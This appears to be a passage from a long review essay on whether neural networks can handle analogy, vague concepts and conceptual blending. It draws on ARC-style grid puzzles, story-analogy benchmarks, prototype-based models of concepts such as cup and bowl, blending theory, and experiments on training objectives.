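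In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested consistency in a simpler way. They generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, each with three example pairs and ten test grids. The best of eight open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles and all ten in 23%. A solver that knew every rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would solve all ten in about 60% of puzzles, so occasional slips can't explain the result. The model probably had only a partial rule in many cases. It did well on "centre" (83%) and badly on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%).

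The team also examined the network's internal state after it had read the examples. They measured how often a puzzle's internal state was closer to that of another puzzle with the same label than to that of one with a different label, where chance is 50%. In the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73% for the operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% for the concept, such as "inside and outside". The figure for the operation was still 72% when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the network represents something more abstract than the look of the grids, but this matches the operation better than the concept. Mondorf and colleagues have not established that the network uses this grouping to find its answers.

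### Is it just practice?

The rise in scores may show that neural networks face no barrier to this kind of analogy, or it may mostly reflect heavy training and search on a format that every AI company knows.

ARC Prize takes the second view of the first two versions of its benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a company can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that the leading models have had this kind of dense training, whether deliberately or not. As evidence, it quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's colour codes ("Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)") although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

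A small experiment by Beger and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as & and @, much as others had done with the alphabet in letter strings. Over two runs on ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its average accuracy fell from about 23% to about 15%. The labels don't affect the rules, so familiarity with the digits must have helped. But it accounts for only part of the model's ARC-AGI-1 score, because the model kept about four-fifths of that score with symbols.

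None of this shows that neural networks face a limit in principle. Official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish, each with its own rule. A network that practises on a million puzzles and then solves an unfamiliar one has still transferred a relation to new material. It has generalised less far than a person who solves the puzzle without practice, so it is fair to criticise its efficiency.

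In a side experiment, Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million weights from scratch on their puzzles. With three example pairs per puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right. With 24 pairs, it got 77%, more than any of the large models had managed with three. The network's design was the same in both cases, so the failures with three pairs came from a shortage of examples. ARC, however, is meant to test what a solver can do with only a few examples.

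Success on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to attribute to practice on similar tasks. Its designers tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games, and players get no instructions. Companies could still have trained on similar games, because a preview came out in July 2025, and it is unclear how much any such training contributed to Astra's score. ARC Prize says that Astra meets the benchmark's standard but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

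The first reading is therefore better for relations between exact concepts in a small artificial world. A barrier in principle is not credible there, and prohibitive resource requirements look unlikely to be a barrier, given that ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months. Those scores don't show whether solvers use the intended concepts. So far, solvers usually do, but less often than people.

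Grid puzzles become vague when someone has to decide how far a rule extends. For the task with a grey cell in each row, one program that generates extra examples extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions and colouring the row according to the region that contains the grey cell. This agrees with all the original pairs, but a solver has little reason to expect it. When Beger and colleagues ran the models' programs on puzzles extended in ways like this, only about 3% of the programs passed. The researchers don't count this against the models. They excluded such shifts from their main test and left conceptual slippage, such as the move from "letter" to "group of letters" in iijjkk, for later work.

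## Concepts with blurred boundaries and analogies between stories

Letter strings and grid puzzles mostly use exact concepts, but everyday concepts are rarely exact. Nobody can say exactly at what height a man becomes tall, and if John is of medium height, "John is tall" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Hampton (2007) points out in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that "bald", "red", "chair" and "vegetable" also have borderline cases.

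Borderline cases lead to the heap paradox. If taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, then you can keep taking grains and still have a heap. But eventually only one grain is left, which is not a heap. Some logicians have responded by allowing degrees of truth, although Hampton thinks their systems do little to explain how people reason.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein found a different kind of blur in the word "game". Some games involve competition, some need skill, some depend on luck and some use a ball, but he could find nothing that all of them share. He called the overlapping similarities a family resemblance. *Wittgenstein and Word Meaning* (Jurafsky and Matsumoto, 2017), a set of Stanford lecture slides, illustrates this with four games that have the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD. Any two share two features, but no feature occurs in all four. Such a concept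 can also grow, as "game" did when video games appeared.

Blurred concepts make analogies riskier for both people and machines. In *Modelling Analogical Reasoning*, Votsis discusses an example from the philosopher John Norton. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can safely conclude that all samples do, because bismuth is a chemical element and its samples have the same internal structure. If some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, the same conclusion is false, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Votsis proposes that an analogy is more trustworthy the more uniform its concepts are in the respects that matter. He grants that many everyday concepts are not uniform, but argues that natural science gradually refines its concepts until they are.

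So someone who draws an analogy with an everyday concept has to judge whether the source and the target are alike in the respect that the conclusion depends on, not just whether they are both "games" or both "wax".

### Cups, bowls and concept spaces

In the 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of containers and asked what each one was. People agreed on the typical drawings but often disagreed about those in between, such as a container too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup, according to *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021). The contents also mattered. A container with food in it is a bowl, according to Jurafsky and Matsumoto's slides.

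The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a geometric theory that can describe such results. In a concept space, each thing is a point, each dimension is a quality such as weight or temperature, and distance stands for dissimilarity. Human colour space, for instance, has the dimensions of hue, brightness and saturation. A concept is a region of the space, and Gärdenfors expects these regions to be convex, meaning that anything between two instances of a concept is also an instance. For example, a shade between two reds should also be red.

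Gärdenfors (2018), in *From Sensations to Concepts*, suggests that people notice clusters of similar things and take the average of each cluster as its prototype. Every other point then belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. A learner can acquire a concept this way from a few examples, without seeing anything outside it. This also works for concepts based on family resemblance, because the four games above have an average even though no actual game matches it.

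The nearest-prototype rule still draws sharp lines, however. To blur them, *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) lets membership fall off exponentially with distance. When several concepts compete for the same object, dividing by the sum gives each one a share:

membership in concept i = exp(−c·dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−c·dⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the object's distance from the prototype of concept i, the sum runs over all competing concepts, and c controls how quickly membership falls.

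Suppose that the only dimension is the ratio of width to height, and that c is 2. The typical cup has a ratio of 1.0 and the typical bowl 2.5. (These numbers are illustrative, not Labov's.) An object with a ratio of 1.6 is 0.6 away from the typical cup and 0.9 from the typical bowl.

- The weight for "cup" is exp(−2 × 0.6), or about 0.30.
- The weight for "bowl" is exp(−2 × 0.9), or about 0.17.
- The share for "cup" is 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.165), or about 0.65.

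The object is therefore about 0.65 cup and 0.35 bowl. At a ratio of 1.75, halfway between the prototypes, the shares are equal. A larger c makes the boundary sharper, so with c at 10 the same object is 0.95 cup.

The formula also helps to separate membership from typicality, which is how good an example something is. A robin and a penguin are both clearly birds, but most English speakers consider the robin more typical. Some researchers concluded that the two judgments must come from different mental processes. Hampton argues that both depend on similarity to the prototype, but typicality keeps rising with similarity after membership levels off at 1. This model fitted people's judgments of 482 items in 17 categories very well.

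A tall, narrow tube with a ratio of 0.1 shows the difference. Its share for "cup" is 0.95, the same as for the perfect cup, because the formula only compares how similar the tube is to a cup and to a bowl. But its weight before the division is 0.17, compared with 1 for the perfect cup, so it is a very atypical cup. If "vase" were added as a third concept, the tube would probably no longer count as a cup.

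To include context, the model needs another dimension. In Gärdenfors's theory, a concept combines regions from several domains, with weights for how much each domain matters, as *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016) explains. Let the second dimension be the contents, with 0 for a drink and 1 for food. The typical cup is at 0 and the typical bowl at 1. If contents count half as much as shape and the two differences are added, the results for the same object are:

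| Contents | Distance from cup | Distance from bowl | Share for "cup" | Ratio at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| Coffee | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Food | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

The object's shape stays the same, but people call it a bowl when it holds food. Labov's definition of "cup" is similar. Features such as a handle, a saucer or use for hot liquids widen the range of shapes that people always call a cup. The further a shape falls outside that range, the less likely people are to use the word.

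### Is vagueness hard for a network?

There is a strong argument that it isn't. An embedding is already a point in a space, and similar things tend to have similar embeddings. The last step of a language model even has the same form as the membership formula. The model gives each possible next word a score s, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of word i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

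If each score is −c times a distance, this is the formula for cups and bowls. A network can therefore represent graded membership without any special design, which makes it hard to believe there is a barrier in principle here. If anything, networks should have more trouble with exact rules than with blurred ones.

The opposing argument is that the difficult part is choosing the dimensions and their weights, which has to happen before the formula can be applied. In the cup example, a person decided that shape and contents matter, and that contents count half as much. Other situations call for other dimensions. On a camping trip, an empty tin will do as a cup if it doesn't leak or burn the fingers, and its width hardly matters. Dimensions like "tall" and "big" also need a standard of comparison, since, as Hampton says, a big ant is smaller than a small elephant. A network can learn from its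 training data which dimensions matter in common situations, but an analogy often puts a concept into a situation where nobody has used it before.

Research on language models lends some support to both arguments. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) tried to estimate qualities such as sweetness by comparing the embedding of a food with the embedding of the phrase "a sweet food". This worked poorly at first because the two kinds of embedding were not aligned. After further training on a small artificial dataset, the method did as well as asking the model to compare foods two at a time, and often better. So the models had the information needed to place foods on a scale of sweetness, but the researchers had chosen sweetness as the dimension.

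*The Grounding Gap* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice. One experiment had language models rate nouns on 14 supplied dimensions and compared the results with people's ratings of 751 nouns. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did substantially better than smaller ones. In another experiment, the models had to generate properties of concepts themselves. They differed from people in what they drew on, and larger models did not come much closer. One would expect these results if models represent the dimensions but don't select them as people do. However, listing properties is only a rough stand-in for choosing what matters in an analogy, and a list that differs from people's isn't necessarily a bad one.

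Context moves the boundaries of concepts in these systems. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models that process both images and text gave the same colour different names on different objects, as people do when they call orange hair "red". The models agreed well with people about prototypical colours but diverged significantly on the others, the cases where vagueness matters.

Emotions show a similar contrast. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared the judgments of people and models across 28 categories. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76 for gratitude, depending on the model, but only between 0.10 and 0.15 for approval. Agreement tended to be higher for emotions that are explicit in the wording of a text. Words like "thanks" make gratitude easy to spot, whereas approval often has to be inferred from the situation.

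Even recent models often disagree with people about what is typical. *Hey, guess what* (October 2026) tested 28 combinations of models and prompts on judgments about everyday events, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only GPT-5.4, when it wrote out its reasoning first, scored above 0.4 for both typical events (0.43) and atypical events (0.51). If two judges each said "typical" half the time, a score of 0.43 would mean they agreed on about 72% of cases. People also disagree with each other about typicality, so perfect agreement isn't a reasonable target, but most of the models scored well below GPT-5.4.

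None of these studies suggests that vagueness itself is a hard limit for neural networks. The models did better when a prototype, a telling word or a researcher's question showed them what to attend to than when they had to work it out themselves.

### Right boundaries, wrong details

A network can also group things much as people do and still miss the structure within each group. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on categories such as birds and furniture. LeCun, a coauthor, had predicted that language alone would never produce human-like intelligence. Clusters of the models' embeddings matched human categories well above chance, but the distance between an item and its category name was only weakly related to how typical people considered the item. For example, the models grouped robins and penguins with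 birds but didn't reliably place robins closer to the word "bird".

Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in compression. Treating all birds alike takes less information than remembering that penguins swim and don't fly. On their account, language models are tuned to compress, while people keep more detail because they need it to deal with varied situations. Some small, older networks matched human categories better than much larger ones, so size was not the decisive factor.

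This is weaker evidence of a limit than it may seem, because the first version of the paper analysed the embeddings that words have when they enter the network, before any layer has processed the context. Most of a transformer's computation happens after that point, so later layers could represent typicality well even if these starting embeddings do not. However, the October study of everyday events suggests that the models' answers also differ from people's.

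Typicality matters for analogy because it affects how safely we can infer that a property of one category member holds for another. If robins have a disease, that is a better reason to expect it in sparrows than in penguins. A system that treats every bird as equally typical will make both inferences with the same confidence.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of mismatch in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to apply them by classifying examples, producing new ones or editing existing ones. The models defined the concepts correctly more than nine times out of ten, but often failed to apply the ones they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When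 asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers argue that an examiner can infer a lot from a student's good definition because people who can define a concept misunderstand it in only a limited number of ways. If a model's mistakes don't follow the human pattern, the same definition is much weaker evidence of understanding. The models that wrote a correct program for a grid puzzle and then broke their own rule had a similar problem.

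But vagueness can't be the cause of the failure with the poem, because "ABAB" is close to an exact concept, as are several of the concepts from game theory. The study shows that a network can produce a correct definition of a concept and still misapply it, whether or not the concept is vague. A model's good definition of "cup" is therefore not proof that the model would sort Labov's drawings as people do, though the study doesn't show that it would sort them badly.

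### Which story is the better match?

Analogies between stories often involve vague concepts, because a reader has to match characters and events that may share only a loosely defined role. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early program that could replace "a lion watched a fat bull" and "a fox observed a crow" with one description, a predator stalking its prey. The program needed hand-built rules to do this, and the question is whether a language model can do it without them.

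Webb, Holyoak and Lu used stories from Gentner's laboratory in their study comparing GPT-3 with college students. The laboratory's best-known story is about a hawk and a hunter. The hunter's arrows have no feathers, so he misses the hawk. She gives him some of her feathers, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In the matching story, a country offers to sell some of its computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises never to attack again.

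In the test, the solver reads a source story and chooses the better match from two others. Both contain the same kinds of event as the source, but only one preserves what causes what. In a wrong match for the story of the hawk, the country might offer the computers, but the neighbour might make peace for an unrelated reason. The test follows Gentner's principle of systematicity, under which shared causes count for more than shared events. GPT-3 did worse than the students on this test, unlike on most of the others, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests.

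The team also gave GPT-3 the tumour problem, which it solved after it was given the story about the general. However, psychology textbooks have printed the problem with its solution for decades, so GPT-3 may have reproduced the answer from its training data.

In the same paper where they moved letters and blanks, Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with pairs of stories. They found that the order of the two answers affected the GPT models but not people. A model can favour one position and still have a good average score. Suppose it recognises the better match in only 60% of cases and picks the first story in the rest. It will score 100% when the right answer comes first and 60% when it comes second, for an average of 80%.

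Lewis and Mitchell also reworded the stories while keeping the events and their causes. Rewording shouldn't affect a solver that compares causal structure, but the GPT models appeared more sensitive to it than people were. Lewis and Mitchell stated this result more cautiously than the effect of answer order. The two effects suggest that the models relied partly on wording and position. They don't show that the models ignored the causes, because a solver that did so could not do better than chance on pairs with the same events.

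In ARN (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives), a larger benchmark that Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues published in 2024, two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Paid volunteers had written the short stories to illustrate sayings such as "slow and steady wins the race". In one pair, one story is about a business owner who looks back in tears on hard early years but regrets nothing, and the other is about a young presenter in a small village who becomes stronger with each obstacle.

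Each of the 1,096 items has a source story, a matching story and a distractor with a different proverb. A match can be near, with similar characters, goals or settings, or far, with only the message in common. The distractors also come in near and far versions. The hardest items combine a far match with a near distractor, so surface similarities point to the wrong answer.

Language models handled near matches fairly well but struggled with far ones. Without solved examples, GPT-4 scored below chance (about half right) on far matches, which means that surface similarity was misleading it. Solved examples and written reasoning helped, but people still did clearly better.

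### Looking inside for the missing analogy

A model might represent an analogy internally and still give the wrong answer, as smaller models sometimes did with word analogies. McGovern and colleagues looked for this in stories from ARN and in Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo. In the sermons, the task is to find phrases with the same pattern, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded".

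Researchers compared two methods. In prompting, they give a network a source passage and 20 candidates, and the network scores each candidate. In probing, they train a very simple program, the probe, to identify the matching candidates using the network's internal state. If the probe succeeds where prompting fails, the network may contain information that it doesn't use.

The measure is mean average precision. For each correct candidate in the ranking, it takes the share of candidates up to that point that are correct, then averages these shares. If the correct candidates are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

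| Method | Stories | Sermons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights), prompted | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 (1 billion weights), prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3, best probe | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Distance between the passages only | – | 0.98 |

On Augustine's sermons, the probe scored 0.93 and the prompted Llama models less than 0.2, but the probe may have detected where the phrases were rather than that they were parallel. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the models have hidden knowledge, which gives their paper its title. The last row of the table undermines this conclusion. Augustine's parallel phrases usually stand close together, so a method that measures only the distance between two phrases does better than the probe. The probe used embeddings taken from the whole sermon, which can carry information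 about position, whereas the researchers had shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove that clue.

For stories, the probe and the prompted Llama models did about equally poorly, all scoring about 0.35. The smaller prompted model ranked a matching story above a non-matching one 49% of the time, and the larger model did so 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. A probe can also fail because it is too simple to decode a complicated representation, so its low score doesn't prove that the information is absent.

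GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 put such pairs in the right order 89% of the time. Anyone who claims that neural networks can't recognise analogies between stories has to explain this result, since the candidates included near distractors as well as far matches. The figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's earlier result, because McGovern and colleagues removed badly written stories and changed the task from choosing between two stories to ranking twenty. The benchmark had also been public for some time.

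A model may also have an easier way to reach these answers than structure mapping. If it knows the proverbs, it could label each story with the one that fits best and then look for the same label. It would not have to match the business owner with the presenter or the early losses with the obstacles in the village. This would still take some skill with vague concepts, because the stories don't include their proverbs and many fit more than one. But the model would be applying a generalisation that people had already made and put into words, and there is no proverb for the hawk's bargain with the hunter.

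## Conceptual blending and how well models do it

A houseboat is a new concept, unlike an object halfway between a cup and a bowl, which is a borderline case of two existing concepts. Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who developed the standard theory of how people form new concepts like this, regard blending as a basic mental operation. In *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2003), they mention the suggestion that thought and language depend on the most complex kind of blending. This is the main support for the claim about blending in premise 1.

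Their best-known example is an imagined race between two boats. In 1993 a catamaran sailed from San Francisco to Boston, trying to beat the time of 76 days and 8 hours that a clipper had set in 1853. A sailing magazine reported that the catamaran was 4.5 days ahead of the clipper's "ghost".

According to Fauconnier and Turner, a reader understands this with four mental spaces, small packets of ideas that people put together as they think and talk. Two are input spaces, one for each voyage. The generic space contains what the voyages have in common, a boat sailing from San Francisco to Boston. In the blended space, both boats leave San Francisco on the same day.

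Three processes then give the blend properties that the inputs lacked. Composition combines parts of both inputs, creating new relations such as one boat's lead over the other. Completion fills in the scene from background knowledge. Two boats on the same course look like a race, so the reader adds rivalry and the wish to win. In elaboration, the reader imagines how the scene continues, for example with the catamaran pulling away. Because the blend stays connected to the inputs, the reader can also conclude that the catamaran has been faster than the clipper on their real voyages.

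In the simplest blends, one input provides the general pattern and the other fills it in. Fauconnier and Turner call a blend double-scope when both inputs help organise the result, even if they clash. They consider such blends a powerful source of human creativity.

### Four ways to combine a house and a boat

The same two inputs can produce different blends, depending on which parts correspond. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen worked this out in algebraic notation. In *Notation for Conceptual Blending* (Goguen, 2001), a house is an object on land that a resident lives in, and a boat is an object on water that a passenger rides in. The generic space contains a person who uses an object. Goguen describes four blends:

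| Blend | House and boat | Resident and passenger | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houseboat | Become one object | Become one person | Water |
| Boathouse | Remain two objects | The boat takes the resident's place | House on land, boat on water |
| Boat for moving houses | Remain two objects | The house takes the passenger's place | Boat on water |
| Amphibious motor home | Become one object | Become one person | Land and water |

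Goguen judges a blend by tracing each item of the generic space into it along two routes, one through "house" and one through "boat". For the houseboat, "object" becomes "house" on one route and "boat" on the other, and both routes end at the houseboat. For the boathouse, the route through "house" ends at the boathouse, while the route through "boat" ends at the boat inside it. The more often the two routes end at the same thing, the purer the blend. Goguen found that ranking the four blends this way matched his intuitions, although he had to correct an earlier paper that had ranked the motor home below the other three.

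A pushout is the standard mathematical way to join two structures along a shared part, but it gives only one result. In a set of slides, Goguen (2000) rejected pushouts for blending because "house" and "boat" have four different blends, none of which is a less complete version of another.

Goguen wrote the generic space by hand, and he had to leave out where the object is, because a house is on land and a boat is on water. COINVENT, a European research project, tried to automate this step. The method, which Eppe, Maclean and colleagues (2018) describe in *A computational framework for conceptual blending*, works roughly like this:

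1. Combine everything known about the two inputs. The result is on land and on water at once, which the program treats as a contradiction.
2. Make one input more general, for example by removing "on land" from the house.
3. Combine the inputs again, and keep generalising until the contradictions are gone.
4. Score the resulting blends and discard the poor ones.

Removing "on land" from the house leads to the houseboat, while removing "on water" from the boat leads to a boat that someone lives in on land. The program searches through such choices using priorities assigned to the facts. Eppe and colleagues used it to produce blends in mathematics and music. But people still had to supply the descriptions and the priorities, which is much the same weakness that Mitchell saw in early structure-mapping programs.

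### Does the theory predict anything?

The main criticism of blending theory is that it can explain any result after the fact. Fauconnier and Turner's discussion of the phrase "dolphin-safe" illustrates the problem. On a can of tuna, the phrase means that the fishing did not harm dolphins. Applied to diving, it could mean that dolphins protect the divers, or that the divers swim safely by imitating dolphins. The theory can describe a network of spaces for each meaning, but it doesn't predict which meaning a listener will choose.

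The theory includes principles for good blends. For instance, a blend should form a tightly integrated whole, preserve useful relations from the inputs and let people work out where it came from. But most of these principles apply only "other things being equal", and Fauconnier and Turner say that they often compete. Because the theory doesn't fix how much each principle counts, a theorist can usually find one that favours whatever blend people made.

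Fauconnier and Turner compare the construction of meaning to the evolution of species, which follows coherent principles in a very rich environment. The comparison suggests that blending theory could be a good theory even if it cannot predict which blends people will form, since evolution is a good theory and biologists cannot predict which species will evolve. But biologists can test evolution in many other ways, such as against fossils and genes, so blending theory needs tests of its own.

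Computer models offer a better reply because they have to be specific. Eppe and colleagues treat a boat that carries a house as a poor blend that a program should rule out. That judgment can be disputed, because Goguen had heard from people who had seen boats carrying prefabricated houses across water. This reply defends particular programs, not the general theory. To test a network, researchers need only a clear standard for a good blend, even if the theory doesn't explain how people find one.

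### One property from two concepts

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) sets the most detailed standard so far, and has since been revised to include models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers drew pairs of unrelated things, such as "Adam Smith" and "bacteria", from a list of 283 and asked 35 language models to connect the two by a chain of facts (association), find an analogy between them, and blend them.

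In a genuine blend, both inputs must organise the same property. One example in the instructions is "liquid franchise", a blend of democracy and banking. Democracy allocates votes and banking allocates credit, so a liquid franchise allocates transferable shares of votes. A list with one property from each input doesn't count, and neither does using one input as an adjective, as in "a radioactive solar system". The blend should also have an emergent property, one that neither input has alone. A cyborg, for instance, can have parts replaced without waiting for tissue to heal.

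The models had to name the blend, state its generic space and list four to six properties. A panel of three language models judged the answers. A blend was valid if its generic space was specific and fitted both inputs. A separate integration score measured whether the inputs shared a property and whether the blend had an emergent property. Invalid blends got zero for integration.

| Solver | Valid associations | Valid analogies | Valid blends | Integration score |
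|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9% | 60.0% | 83.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 86.7% | 56.7% | 41.7% |
| Phi-4 | 33.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Average of 35 models | 59.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 34% |
| People | 22.1% | 32.9% | 12.8% | 1.3% |

On average, blending was the hardest of the three tasks for the models, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at blending than at analogy. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, was the only model that produced valid blends less often than people did.

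The models usually failed by proposing a generic space that fitted only one input. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange. That describes bread, but gas exchange doesn't make the air spaces in a leaf. When the models did find a valid generic space, 97.1% of their blends were coherent. Schapiro and colleagues therefore call the generic space an "abstraction bottleneck". They suggest, but did not test, that an analogy is easier because it describes one thing using a structure that the other already has, whereas a blend requires a new description that covers both.

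The judging is a weak point. One of the researchers rated 60 answers without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with its majority on 66% of the individual judgments, or 75% when the panel was unanimous. For photosynthesis and bread, the only answer the panel accepted from the leading models described an activating agent that makes an inert substance "rise" into an energy-rich product, but it is debatable whether anything in photosynthesis rises. Whether a description "fits both inputs" is a vague question, and some of the apparent failures and successes are probably borderline cases. The scores also differ by multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on only 30 pairs per task. GPT-5.6 Sol's ten-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would then come from three pairs.

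The comparison with people is weaker still. The researchers recruited 120 adults online and kept 75 after screening out those who seemed to have used AI. Each person did five items per task in a web form that asked for ideas as short, separate statements. Skipped items scored zero, so the human scores reflect patience as well as ability. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that scientists and artists might do better. The result counts against the claim that models are worse than ordinary people at blending, at least in this format, but it doesn't show that they can match people who come up with valuable new concepts.

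The models' blends also resembled one another. Given "opera" and "documentary film", a Claude model invented a "testimony opera" and a Gemini model a "docu-opera". Both used archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. Of the concepts that models invented by blending, 37.3% shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair, compared with 2.6% of concepts invented by analogy.

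### Tarot cards and a sliced moon

*The Way We Prompt* (Sato, 2025) examines how models respond when told to fuse distant subjects. Combining the periodic table with tarot cards produced text that seemed coherent but had no scientific basis, which Sato calls a prompt-induced hallucination. Combining traditional crafts with a tiling pattern that never repeats led to changes in tone or meaning. Sato reports that both effects can be reproduced in several models.

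The paper is a review, and it gives no sample sizes, scores or comparison prompts. Asking about the periodic table and tarot separately would be a useful control for whether combining them causes the errors. A request to combine chemistry with fortune-telling also invites invention, so an imaginative answer is not necessarily a mistake. Sato also defines the blended space as whatever the model writes, so no answer could fail to be a blend. The examples show that models will readily combine distant subjects, but not how well they do it.

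Ge and Parikh (2021), in *Visual Conceptual Blending with Large-scale Language and Vision Models*, had a language model fill in blanks such as "the moon is like a ..." and turned its answers into descriptions of pictures, such as a moon sliced like an orange. They then gave 20 descriptions, half of them their own, to three image generators, and nine people answered each question about each pair of pictures. People preferred the pictures from the two generators that used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, to those from an older generator without it.

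The experiment ranked the three generators but did not measure how often any of them produced a good blend, and all three are long out of date. The descriptions were also quite simple. A moon sliced like an orange is still a moon with one borrowed property, so it would probably fail Schapiro and colleagues' test. Ge and Parikh left more complex blends for future work, such as the houseboat, which takes a different property from each input.

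### Planning the punchline

These studies describe failures but don't isolate their causes. To isolate causes, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, used artificial tasks in which they controlled everything the network had seen. One task copies the structure of a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents the joke has to think of the punchline before the question, because the punchline connects "shoes" with "spies".

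In the experiment, "parents" stand for punchlines, and each has a set of "children". The network is trained on examples of two children followed by their parent, and has to produce new ones. Its score is the share of its answers that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another. Suppose a network gives 100 answers and 70 are correct. If 50 of those 70 come from the training data and 5 of the other 20 are repeats, the score is 15%.

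The best strategy is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training, the ordinary way to train a language model, steers the network away from this strategy. During training, the network predicts the parent with both correct children already in its input, so it only needs to look up the parent they share. Because this shortcut works so well, training does little to teach the network to choose the parent in advance.

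The network then has to learn which children can follow which, which takes far more data. If m parents have n children each, there are m·n parent-child links but about m·n² sibling pairs. For 10 parents with 100 children each, that is 1,000 links but about 100,000 pairs.

Putting the parent first would avoid the difficulty in this task, but no such reordering works for the other three. In one, the network learns a web of connections and has to name three points that are all connected to one another. In the other two, it has to list, in jumbled order, connections that together form a circle or a line. No part of these answers naturally comes first, so the network has to plan each answer as a whole.

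Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with two alternatives. The first combines next-token training with teacherless training, in which the network has to predict the whole answer at once, given meaningless filler in place of the correct earlier tokens. The second uses diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden tokens. They produce an answer by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps.

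Teacherless training raised the scores of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the two that involve finding connections. Gemma also copied its training data much less. Teacherless training helped a much smaller GPT-2 model little or not at all, but a diffusion model of similar size scored up to five times as high as GPT-2 did with next-token training.

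The second change was to the source of randomness. A language model usually varies its answers by picking each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Nagarajan and colleagues instead put a meaningless random string, or seed, in front of every training example and gave the network new seeds during the test. The network then produced varied answers even when it always chose the most probable token. Without seeds, Gemma scored almost nothing at any temperature because it kept giving the same few answers.

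The researchers don't know why this works. They tentatively suggest that a seed lets the network settle on one idea at the start, whereas ordinary sampling makes it keep many ideas open at every token. In the small GPT-2 model, the advantage of seeds on the two connection tasks depended on a common setting that limits each choice to the most probable tokens. Seeds did not help diffusion models. A model also needs special training to use seeds, so nobody can simply add them to an existing chatbot.

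These findings don't establish a barrier in principle. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the problem as inefficient use of data and expect the gap between the training methods to shrink as the training set grows. Their only test on a more realistic task was summarizing news articles. Teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one dataset, but not consistently on the other.

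### Architecture, training or sampling?

The architecture is the least likely cause of the low scores. The Gemma experiments raised scores fivefold by changing the training objective. The network was the same and still wrote its answers one token at a time, so neither the transformer design nor token-by-token writing could have caused the low scores. In Schapiro and colleagues' test, the share of valid blends ranged from 6.7% to 83.3% across language models, and at least one model found a valid blend for every pair. A shared architectural limit would not produce such a range, although the models also differ in size and training data.

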